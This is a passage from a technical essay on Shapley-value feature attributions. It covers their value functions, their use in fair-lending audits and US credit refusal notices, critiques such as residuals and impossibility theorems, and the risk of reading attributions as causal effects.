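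The observational 0.2 does show that membership carries information about the score. Chen and colleagues suggest using observational attributions to find a model's hidden dependence on a trait that its developers excluded. In their example, a linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and body mass index gets observational credit although the model never uses it. They concede that a simple analysis of correlations could also find features that stand in for an excluded trait.

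But the 0.2 is a poor measure of discrimination. A member of the group who lives outside the district has the best possible score, 0, yet membership still gets an attribution of +0.2. The attribution also depends on the other features in the data. If the lender also records each applicant's school district, and it always matches the home district, membership adds information only when it is the first of the three features added, and its attribution falls to 0.13. With nine matching columns it would be 0.04. Neither change would affect the model's scores or the gap between the groups. An auditor who wants to measure the gap should compare the group averages.

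The 0.2 also can't be used to tell whether the gap is justified. If the input were "defaulted on a loan last year" instead of "lives in the district" and the percentages stayed the same, every number in the table would stay the same too. A lender would have a much stronger business reason for using the second input, but that reason is about how well the input predicts repayment, which the calculation doesn't include.

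An auditor may also want to know whether belonging to the group leads to a worse score, for example because past segregation determined where people live. Answering that question requires the causal value function and a causal graph. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) compared value functions on data from COMPAS, a system that assigns risk scores to defendants awaiting trial. Race got more credit under the causal value function than under the interventional one, which detects only direct effects. This result depends on an assumed ordering of the features, in which race also affects the score through other features.

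Retraining can also change an audit's result. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), if a proxy and a legitimate feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, an audit of a single trained model flags the proxy about half the time. Postcode might rank third in one training run and eighth in the next. The paper concludes that the result depends on the random seed rather than on how much the model relies on the trait, and recommends averaging over many trained models. That conclusion is too strong for interventional attributions, because a new seed can produce a model that really does rely on different inputs. The average describes the lender's training procedure, but applicants get their scores from one particular model, so the auditor has to examine that model and repeat the audit after each retraining.

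The United States recently changed which of these facts matters legally. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to endorse an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its unequal effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule issued in April 2026. The current text, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, still bars lenders from considering race or sex. It covers neutral criteria only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. No value function can establish that intention from the model, because it is a fact about the lender.

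The gap between groups still matters to mortgage lenders, though, because the Supreme Court allows claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB acknowledges this in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the notice that announced the change. The change may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to stop it on October 29, 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from an organisation that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit.

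### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders must also give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, or tell them that they have a right to ask. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal one. It must name the real factor even if an applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

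These requirements remain in force. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one of them about complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation, and that the 2026 rule kept the duty to notify applicants. The version of the interpretation that took effect on July 21, 2026 still has its section on notifications (Federal Reserve, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*).

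The observational value function does not fit this rule. In the original credit example, it would make missed payments the second reason for refusal, although the score does not use them. A lender could leave unused features out of the explanation, but the same problem would arise with features that barely affect the score. Let the score be debt, plus 0.1 times missed payments, plus 0.3 times recent loan applications. The observational attributions are 0.64, 0.46 and 0.3, so a notice with two reasons would name debt and missed payments. The interventional attributions are 1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the notice would correctly name debt and loan applications.

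The interventional value function fits well, and for simple scorecards it matches the regulator's own examples. The official interpretation accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of two examples. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One takes the average over all applicants, the other over applicants who just passed. Suppose the total score is a sum of points, with $g_j(x_j)$ points for factor $j$. The interventional attribution is then

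$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}_B[g_j(X_j)],$$

where $B$ is the background group from which the unknown features come. This holds however strongly the factors are correlated. If $B$ contains all applicants, the formula gives one of the regulator's methods, and if $B$ contains only those at or slightly above the pass mark, it gives the other.

The two groups can produce different reasons. In this made-up scorecard, more points are better and the pass mark is 95.

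| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 40 | 42 |
| Payment record | 30 | 45 | 55 |

Compared with all applicants, this person falls short by 20 points on debt and 15 on payment record, so debt is the main reason. Compared with applicants who barely passed, the person falls short by 22 points on debt and 25 on payment record, so payment record is the main reason. Both answers use the interventional value function, and the regulation permits either.

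Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing applicants with people who just passed, because the notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them and should help applicants learn where they fell short. Lenders may choose a different comparison. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, uses Baseline Shapley. The baseline can be any of several reference profiles, including the nearest point on the boundary between approval and refusal. But the paper's example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input, which may be far better than an applicant needs.

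The attributions add up correctly for any of these profiles. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a correct sum therefore doesn't show that the lender chose a suitable comparison. It also doesn't determine how the notice should be worded. Lenders often group related inputs, and an applicant can't tell from a large attribution for a group about revolving credit whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

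### Where a purpose leaves the choice open

The refusal notice is about as favourable a case as there is for the purpose view, because a written rule specifies what the explanation must do. The rule excludes the observational value function but leaves the comparison group open. It also serves several aims. Shanklin and colleagues find three in the law's history: to deter discrimination, to educate applicants, and to let them correct errors.

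These aims can conflict. Suppose missed payments raise debt through fees and interest, and the score depends only on debt. The rule requires the lender to name debt, the factor it scored. But an applicant who wants to do better next time would also benefit from hearing about the missed payments. The same applicant therefore has a use for both the interventional value function, which gives missed payments an attribution of 0, and the causal one, which gives them 0.4.

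Some problems come from Shapley's formula itself, so changing the value function would not fix them. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 evenly, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove the whole 4. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give this applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work here but not in every case. When an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking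 would give both a zero.

Chen and colleagues hope to avoid the choice by rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two value functions agree. In the credit example, an analyst can keep debt and replace missed payments with the part of them that debt does not predict. Both value functions then assign 1 to debt and 0 to the remainder. But the analyst can also keep missed payments and replace debt with the part that missed payments do not predict, in which case both assign 0.8 to missed payments and 0.2 to the remainder. The analyst still has to choose which factors count as underlying, and the correlations alone cannot determine that.

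So knowing an explanation's purpose helps more with ruling out value functions than with choosing one. It would still keep a lender from putting observational attributions in a refusal notice, and an auditor from treating an interventional zero as proof of equal outcomes.

### Whether users know which one they have

Matching a value function to a purpose also requires knowing which value function produced the attributions, and specialists mix them up. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) says that interventional attributions credit only the features the model uses, then two sentences later assigns that property to observational attributions. It also treats TreeSHAP's path-dependent option as observational, although Liu and colleagues' pair of trees shows that the option can return different values. *Rational Shapley Values* uses "interventional"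 for the causal value function, so a reader who followed Chen and colleagues' advice using that paper's labels would choose the wrong attribution.

The software adds to the confusion because SHAP's default value function for tree models depends on whether the user supplied background data. A developer can look up the setting, but a refused applicant has no way to do so, because under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against anyone. The notice may list only "length of residence", with no number and no information about whom the lender compared the applicant with.

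## The case that no value function is enough

Some critics think that people cannot use Shapley attributions to answer the questions they have, even with the right value function. A model with a single feature is useful for testing this claim because the three value functions always agree on it. They can differ only when some features are known and others are not.

Suppose a feature $x$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and an applicant has $x=0.75$. Two lenders use different models, and in both a higher score is better:

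$$f(x)=\frac{x}{3},\qquad g(x)=1-4(x-0.5)^2.$$

| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average score | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| **Attribution of $x$** | **1/12** | **1/12** |
| Score if $x$ rises to 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The attribution is the same for both models, but raising $x$ slightly improves the applicant's score under $f$ and cuts it by almost a third under $g$. An applicant who knows only the attribution can't tell which will happen.

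### Advice, products and contrasts

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* uses a similar model to argue that attributions make poor advice. The model is $2-(x-1)^2$, the feature $x$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the person has $x=1$. Their score of 2 is the highest the model can give, and the average score is 0, so $x$ gets an attribution of +2. Any change to $x$ would lower their score, but because they know that their $x$ is above average and counts in their favour, they might reasonably conclude that a higher $x$ would be better.

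Comparing the person with someone who got the outcome they want does not solve the problem when there are several features. Shapley's formula averages multiple contributions for each feature, and the effect of changing that feature alone is only one of them.

The paper's main mathematical objection concerns models that multiply features. Suppose $f=x_1x_2$, where the features are independent and average 0. If only one is known, the expected output is 0, so only the full coalition can have a nonzero value, and each feature is credited with half the output. For a person with $x_1=10$ and $x_2=0.1$, the output is 1 and each feature's attribution is 0.5. Yet raising $x_1$ by 1 would increase the output to 1.1, while raising $x_2$ by 1 would increase it to 11.

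The paper attributes the problem to the linearity axiom, which suits models that are sums but has little justification for other models. Without this axiom, one could divide the total equally among the features that aren't dummies and still satisfy the other axioms. That would be unacceptable for a linear model because it ignores the weights. The paper argues that Shapley's formula is just as uninformative about a model that multiplies its features.

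Its other objections come from research on what people want from explanations. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. Shapley attributions compare the prediction with the average prediction, which may not match the output for any actual case. If a model outputs only 0 or 1 and approves 30 per cent of applicants, the attributions explain why an approved applicant got 1 instead of 0.3. An analyst can avoid this by choosing a different comparison, as lenders do for refusal notices.

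People are also selective about causes. In an example the paper borrows from a philosopher, beetles grow long wings in certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people tend to explain its long wings by the temperature, which was necessary, rather than by either mutation, which was not. According to the paper, this preference is fundamentally at odds with dividing the credit among all three. The conflict is milder than that, at least if the temperature and the mutations are independent and each occurs half the time. The temperature then gets an attribution of 0.46 and each mutation gets 0.08, so someone who looks only at the largest attribution gets the answer people prefer.

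The paper also questions whether attributions help developers decide if a model is acceptable. A developer may want to know whether the data contains a processing error, or whether the model would be more accurate without a certain feature. Attributions may indicate where to look, but they don't directly show either.

### Measuring what the average hides

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, propose attaching a warning to attributions that leave out a lot. They give the example of a university that bases admissions only on gender and department:

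$$f(g,d)=g+d-2gd.$$

Here $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, $d$ is 1 or −1 for the two departments, and the university admits applicants who score above 0. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0, so the university rejects her. A man with the same application scores 2 and gets in. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, her attributions for gender and department are both 0. Adding gender first raises her expected score from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers her score from 1 to 0. Shapley's formula averages the two changes, so they cancel.

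A Shapley residual measures how much a feature's contribution varies from one coalition to another. To compute it, picture each coalition as a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two corners that differ by one feature. For feature $i$, label each edge that adds $i$ with the amount $i$ contributes there, and label all other edges 0. Call this list of labels $\nabla_i v$. Next, look for a game $v_i$ whose own differences along the edges, $\nabla v_i$, come as close as possible to these labels, by least squares. The residual is whatever the best game can't reproduce:

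$$r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i.$$

If the empty coalition is worth 0, the worth of the full coalition in $v_i$ is feature $i$'s Shapley value. The residual therefore measures what is lost when one number replaces all of the feature's contributions. It is zero only if the feature contributes the same amount to every coalition.

With two features, the length of the residual is half the difference between what a feature contributes when added first and when added second. For gender in the admissions example, these contributions are 1 and −1, so the residual has length 1. In the credit model that ignores missed payments, missed payments contribute 0.8 when added first and 0 when added second under the observational rule, so the residual is 0.4. Under the interventional rule, they contribute 0 either way, so the residual is 0. Interventional residuals reflect interactions between features in the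 model, while observational ones also reflect correlations in the data.

Residuals for groups of features can show which ones interact. For an input of $(1,1,1)$ and independent features with mean 0, every feature has an attribution of 1 in both $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $x_1+2x_2x_3$. In the second model, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have non-zero residuals, but the pair has a residual of zero. So these two features interact with each other and not with $x_1$.

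Kumar and colleagues also computed residuals for a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the hour and the light level. In one case, the average prediction was 0.24. Adding the light level first raised the prediction to 0.40, but adding it after the hour lowered the prediction from 0.25 to 0.01. The attribution of light is the average of this rise of 0.16 and fall of 0.24, which is −0.04. That looks negligible, even though the residual for light is large.

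The method can handle only about 20 or 30 features because it goes through every coalition, and Kumar and colleagues did not test whether its warnings help anyone make better decisions. The residuals also detect only interactions, so they don't show whether a feature's own effect is curved. In the one-feature example, the residual is 0 for both $f$ and $g$ because a single feature has nothing to interact with, yet the scores move in opposite directions when $x$ rises. Kumar and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that users know what to expect when a feature without interactions changes.

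### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn examples like $f$ and $g$ into a general result. They consider a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. The user can apply any rule that depends only on the attributions. The rule's specificity is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it accepts the second when that one is true. Both are measured on the model for which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

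$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the right total, as the efficiency axiom requires. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Interventional Shapley attributions have both properties, and so do integrated gradients under mild conditions. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously near the case and that some background data lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any of the local behaviours in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as moderately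 sized neural networks are.

The proof works because an attribution depends on the model's average output, which depends on what the model does far from the case. In the one-feature example, suppose the applicant cares only about changes of up to 0.1. We can leave $f$ unchanged for $x$ above 0.65 and continue it below that point as a straight line with a different slope. Changing the slope there from 1/3 to about −0.06 lowers the attribution at 0.75 from 1/12 to 0, and changing it to about −4.8 lowers the attribution to −1. The effect of any small change the applicant makes stays the same. We can adjust $g$ in the same way so that its attribution is also 0, and then no rule based on the attribution can distinguish the two models.

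A positive attribution does not imply that raising the feature would raise the model's output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that changing the feature would have no effect. The slope of the model at the applicant's feature values is a much simpler measure, and it does show how the output would respond to small enough changes.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead about a typical trained model. It doesn't apply to linear models, where dividing a feature's interventional attribution by the feature's distance from its average gives its weight exactly. The proof also doesn't cover observational attributions of correlated features, which are not linear in the required sense. (In the credit example, debt gets 0.6 instead of the 1 it would get by itself.) Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for these attributions but leave it to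 future work. Switching to the observational rule still doesn't avoid the problem in general, because the two rules agree when the features are independent.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, to show that the problem isn't confined to the worst case. They state that at $x=1$ the attribution and the slope have different signs at least a quarter of the time. Their calculation assumes that the background values of $x$ average 0, but the statement of the result omits this condition. Without it, the rate can be much lower, only about 1 per cent when $n=2$ and the only background value is 0.9.

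They also ran experiments on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether different methods could tell, for each feature, whether raising or lowering it would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Interventional attributions and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Slopes and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

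The result about raising or lowering a feature is less damaging than it looks. The experiment treated a larger attribution as stronger evidence that raising the feature would increase the output. This reading fails even for linear models. In the credit model where risk equals debt, someone with below-average debt gets a negative attribution for it, but raising the debt would still raise the risk. If the features are distributed symmetrically around their averages, this reading does no better than guessing for any linear model, even though the attributions determine the weights. A fairer test would have accounted for whether each feature was above or below its average. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every possible rule.

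Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels of an image by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, but measuring the effect of one specific change takes only one extra run.

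*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are strongly correlated, no single ranking can match every equally good model, stay the same after retraining and put all the features in order. This result limits explanations of a family of models, while the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to the explanation of a single model.

### Features that settle a prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge attributions by a logical standard. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. They argue that a feature's attribution should be zero exactly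 when the feature is irrelevant.

One of their classifiers has three yes-or-no inputs. It returns $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$. This could describe a lender that judges existing customers by their account record and everyone else by a reference. An existing customer with a bad record and a good reference has the input $(1,0,1)$ and is refused (output 0). Being a customer and having a bad record together guarantee refusal, and no other minimal set does, so the reference is irrelevant. If all eight combinations of inputs are equally likely, the attributions are −1/4 for being a customer, −3/8 for the record and +1/8 for the reference.

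The opposite problem occurs when the applicant is a customer with a good record and a good reference. The lender approves the application. Being a customer is relevant, because together with the good record it guarantees approval, but it receives an attribution of 0.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, not just three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that with four or more features, an irrelevant one can have the largest attribution. Neither proof shows how often this happens in models people use.

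A simpler example appears in a recent overview by the same group. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two yes-or-no inputs and these outputs:

| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |

In one example, both inputs are 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees the output, and changing $x_2$ alone has no effect. But if the four input combinations are equally likely, $x_1$ gets a Shapley attribution of 0 and $x_2$ gets 1/4.

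Huang and Marques-Silva at first doubted that another value function could fix this. For one class of logical circuits, fast algorithms can compute ordinary Shapley attributions, but deciding which features are relevant is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Attributions that were nonzero for exactly the relevant features would be equally hard to compute, because they would identify those features.

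A year later, the group was defending Shapley's formula and blaming only the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, propose several new ones, which ask whether the model's output stays the same, or within a chosen tolerance, instead of averaging the outputs. They also identify types of classifier for which computing the new attributions is feasible, and a cheap change to the SHAP software that removes some of the faults. One way to apply the logical standard is to use

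$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }S\text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This makes the explanation a voting game like Serrano's parliament, where sufficient sets take the place of coalitions that can pass a bill. In the two-input model, $x_1$ now gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. For the rejected customer, being a customer and having a bad record each get 1/2, and the reference gets 0.

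However, the attributions no longer show how much a feature matters to a model that uses all its inputs to some degree. Suppose a risk score equals debt plus 0.1 times missed payments plus 0.3 times recent loan applications, and each feature can take any value. If any feature is unknown, the score could be anything, so only the full set is sufficient. All three features therefore get 1/3, although debt has ten times the weight of missed payments. The rule also gives a set a value of zero if a single unlikely, or even impossible, input would change the prediction.

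Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) recognise part of this problem in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*. They point out that a set of features can carry useful information even if fixing it doesn't guarantee the prediction, because fixing it may still rule out some of the changes that would alter the prediction. They propose two scores that measure how well each feature rules out such changes.

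### Shares of a difference

Defenders of Shapley attributions can reply that many of these critics are testing attributions against a question that attributions don't answer. An attribution divides the difference between a score and the average score among the features, and doesn't describe what would happen if someone changed a feature slightly. In the one-feature example, the applicant's score is 1/12 above average under both models, and $x$ is the only feature that could account for this, so 1/12 is the correct share for $x$ whether a slight increase in $x$ would raise or lower the score.

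This reply also works for products. When $x_1=10$ and $x_2=0.1$, replacing either feature with its average of 0 would bring the output down to 0, so both are necessary for the output to differ from the average. It is therefore reasonable to credit them equally, even though a small change to $x_2$ would affect the output much more than the same change to $x_1$. The reply also applies to the rejected customer's good reference. A good reference makes approval more likely before one knows that the applicant is a customer, so its +1/8 reflects a point in the applicant's favour that the lender ended up ignoring.

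However, the reply justifies the attributions but not the way people use them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite cancer-trial research that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. That is a claim about what would happen if a trial dropped a criterion, and a Shapley value, which is a share of a difference, cannot support it without further evidence. Lenders also need further evidence when they present an attribution as advice on how to improve a score.

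The objection about hidden interactions also still applies. The woman rejected by the university has an average score, so there is no difference to divide, and both of her attributions are correctly zero. But those zeros don't show that the university would have admitted a man with the same application. A residual would at least give an auditor a reason to look further, and rerunning the model with only the gender entry changed would reveal the discrimination immediately.

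The two-input model is a problem for defenders even by their own standards. The output is 1, which is 0.25 above the average of 0.75. By itself, $x_1=1$ raises the expected output by exactly 0.25, the whole difference. By itself, $x_2=1$ raises it by 0.5, so the separate effects add up to 0.5 more than the difference to be explained. Shapley's formula subtracts half of this excess from each input, leaving 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. Someone explaining why the output was above average would probably name $x_1$, because once $x_1=1$ the other input has no effect. All three value functions give the same result here, because the inputs are independent and neither affects the other.

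## What an accurate attribution says about the real outcome

An attribution that is faithful to the model can still mislead people about the real outcome. Sarpong and Commey list three misreadings from published applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution, and that the feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". They say no standard method supports any of these claims without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

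That is too strict for the claim about what caused the prediction, because anyone can test that claim by changing the input and rerunning the model. The claim about a one-unit change fails even for a linear model, unless the person is exactly one unit above average. The claim about the underlying phenomenon is the hardest to correct, because rerunning the model doesn't test it. It is also common in medicine. According to *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, medical researchers often read important features as causes of disease, sometimes without noticing.

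The mistake is easiest to see when a feature is an effect of the outcome. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a teacher who estimates how many hours students studied from their grades. Suppose both quantities are standardised and have a correlation of 0.8. For a student whose grade is one standard deviation above average, the best prediction of study time is 0.8 standard deviations above average. The grade is the only feature, so its attribution is 0.8 under every value function. If the teacher adds a few points to the grade, the prediction goes up, but the student has not studied any longer.

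### Bug reports and renewals

Few people would make that mistake about grades, but it is harder to avoid when a model has many features. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues simulated a company that sells subscriptions. They generated 10,000 customers, trained a boosted-tree model to predict who would renew, and explained it with SHAP. Because they wrote the rules that generated the data, they knew the true effect of every feature.

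According to the attributions, the three most important of the eight features were the customer's discount, advertising spending on the customer, and the number of bugs they reported. Customers who reported more bugs seemed more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts seemed less likely to. Both patterns were real correlations in the data, and the model was right to use them for prediction.

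They arose from a variable missing from the model, how much the customer needed the product. Customers with average need reported a little over half of the bugs they encountered, while those with need one standard deviation above average reported about three quarters. The higher-need customers also used the product more, so they encountered more bugs. In the simulation's code, each bug a customer encounters lowers the log-odds of renewal by about 0.02, and reporting it has no effect. An increase of one standard deviation in need directly raises the log-odds by about 1.26. Customers who report more bugs therefore tend to be those who need the product more and are more likely to renew.

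Discounts went mainly to customers who seemed likely to leave. A customer one standard deviation below average in need got a discount of about 30 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a customer one standard deviation above. The extra discount raised the log-odds of renewal by only 0.04, but the difference in need lowered them by about 2.5.

A different value function would not have removed the error about bug reports, because the model's output does rise with the number of reports. This doesn't matter to a finance team that only wants to forecast revenue. But a team trying to keep more customers would ask the engineers to add bugs if it read the attributions as causal effects.

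### What adjustment can repair

Some of the errors in the simulation can be corrected with the data the company already has. The table compares five of the features.

| Feature | Effect suggested by the attributions | True effect on renewal | How to find the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive | Read it from the model |
| Ad spending | Positive | None | Adjust for usage and time since the last upgrade |
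| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Leave out later interactions with the customer |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Run an experiment |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Run an experiment |

The model estimated the economy's effect correctly because the economy was unrelated to the other features and to the customer's need. Advertising had no effect on renewal, but the company spent more on advertising to heavy users and customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups renewed more often. The model relied on ad spending because it reflected these real causes in one number and the training algorithm favours simple models.

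Dillon and colleagues correct this with double machine learning. One model predicts ad spending from the other features, and another predicts renewal from the same features. The analyst then checks whether the two models' prediction errors are related. The method relies on small random differences in how much the simulated company spent on otherwise identical customers. They found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85).

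For sales calls, the same kind of adjustment would make the attribution less accurate. In the code, an extra call raises the log-odds of renewal by about 0.27 in total. Of this, 0.035 is a direct effect, 0.105 comes from the interactions that the call leads to, and most of the rest comes from the call increasing the customer's need for the product. When a model includes interactions as a feature, its attributions assign them part of the call's effect. Dillon and colleagues therefore trained a model on sales calls alone, and its attributions came closer to the true effect.

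Neither remedy works for discounts, because the company has no measure of need. Double machine learning still estimated a large negative effect after adjusting for every other feature in the data. To learn the true effect, the company would have to give some discounts at random or find a situation close to random assignment, such as a rule that grants a benefit to every customer above a certain revenue.

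Dillon and colleagues suggest that analysts who are unsure whether to adjust for a feature should usually do so. They reason that an unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split real effects, while omitting a necessary one tends to create false effects. But an unnecessary adjustment can also create false effects, as adjusting for glucose did in Martin and Haufe's breakfast example.

### When a model's response is a causal effect

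Zhao and Hastie set out when a model's response to a feature can be read as a causal effect. They start from the partial dependence plot, an older tool that shows a model's average output as one feature changes and the others keep their usual distribution. The height of this curve at the applicant's value is the interventional $v(S)$ for a single feature. Zhao and Hastie point out that its formula is the same as one Pearl had derived for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

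$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_S,X_{\bar S}]\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the real outcome. The right-hand side equals $v_{\text{int}}(S)$ if the model predicts well enough that its output $f(x)$ is the average outcome among people with features $x$. The formula itself holds if the remaining features meet Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that none of them is an effect of the features in $S$ and that they block every back-door path. A back-door path is a connection to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into a feature in $S$. It usually runs through a common cause, like the customer's need for the product.

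Zhao and Hastie apply this to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution doesn't affect the other features, such as the crime rate and the distance to the city centre, and that these features block all the back-door paths. Under these assumptions, the plots suggest that pollution hardly affects prices until it reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal, because the features may not capture every common cause.

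A Shapley attribution requires stricter conditions than a single plot because it uses $v_{\text{int}}$ for every coalition. Each feature is the only known one in some coalition, and none of the others may be an effect of it, so no feature may affect any other. If the outcome also affects none of the features and shares no hidden causes with them, the interventional attributions of a perfect model equal the do-Shapley values of the real outcome. The features can still be correlated, as long as whatever connects them affects the outcome only through the features. The credit example does not meet these conditions if missed payments add fees to a borrower's debt.

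*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that when features affect one another, a partial dependence plot shows only the natural direct effect of a feature, meaning the effect of changing it while the others keep their existing values. The paper also proposes plots of the total effect, which let the other features respond to the change. Both kinds of plot show effects on the model's output, so they describe the real outcome only if the model's errors and any hidden causes are harmless.

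### One model, several kinds of effect

Another of Zhao and Hastie's examples shows why one model rarely gives the right kind of effect for every feature. They predicted the fuel economy of cars from features that include engine size, acceleration and country of origin. Acceleration is a result of the other features, so adjusting for them is correct, and the plot suggests that acceleration has little effect on fuel economy. Country of origin comes before all the other features, so adjusting for them removes the effect it has through engine size. American engines in the data are on average more than twice as large as Japanese ones. Japanese cars go much further on a gallon than American ones in a plain comparison, but only slightly further in the adjusted plots. Both comparisons are correct, but it would be wrong to read the adjusted one as the whole difference between Japanese and American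 cars.

Epidemiologists call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table in a medical paper often lists the coefficient of every variable in a regression. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) gives the example of a study that tests whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking affect both infection and stroke, so the researchers have to adjust for them. The coefficient for HIV then measures its total effect. The coefficient for smoking leaves out the strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely, and the coefficient for age leaves out the effects of age through both smoking and infection.

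A made-up example shows how large the differences can be. It treats every variable as continuous, and each unit of HIV, smoking and age adds 1 directly to a stroke score. Each unit of smoking also adds 0.3 to HIV, and each unit of age adds 0.5 to smoking and 0.2 to HIV. The last column adds a hidden factor that affects both smoking and stroke, a complication that Westreich and Greenland discuss. This factor adds 1 to the stroke score per unit and accounts for half of the variation in smoking among people of the same age.

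| Variable | Total effect | Coefficient, no hidden factor | Coefficient, hidden factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking | 1.3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Age | 1.85 | 1 | 0.75 |

The coefficient for HIV, which the study was designed to estimate, is correct in both cases. With the hidden factor, however, the coefficient for smoking is too high even as a direct effect, and the one for age is too low, although the hidden factor is unrelated to age. Among people who smoke equally, the older ones tend to have less of the hidden factor because their age accounts for more of their smoking, so they appear healthier than their age alone would make them.

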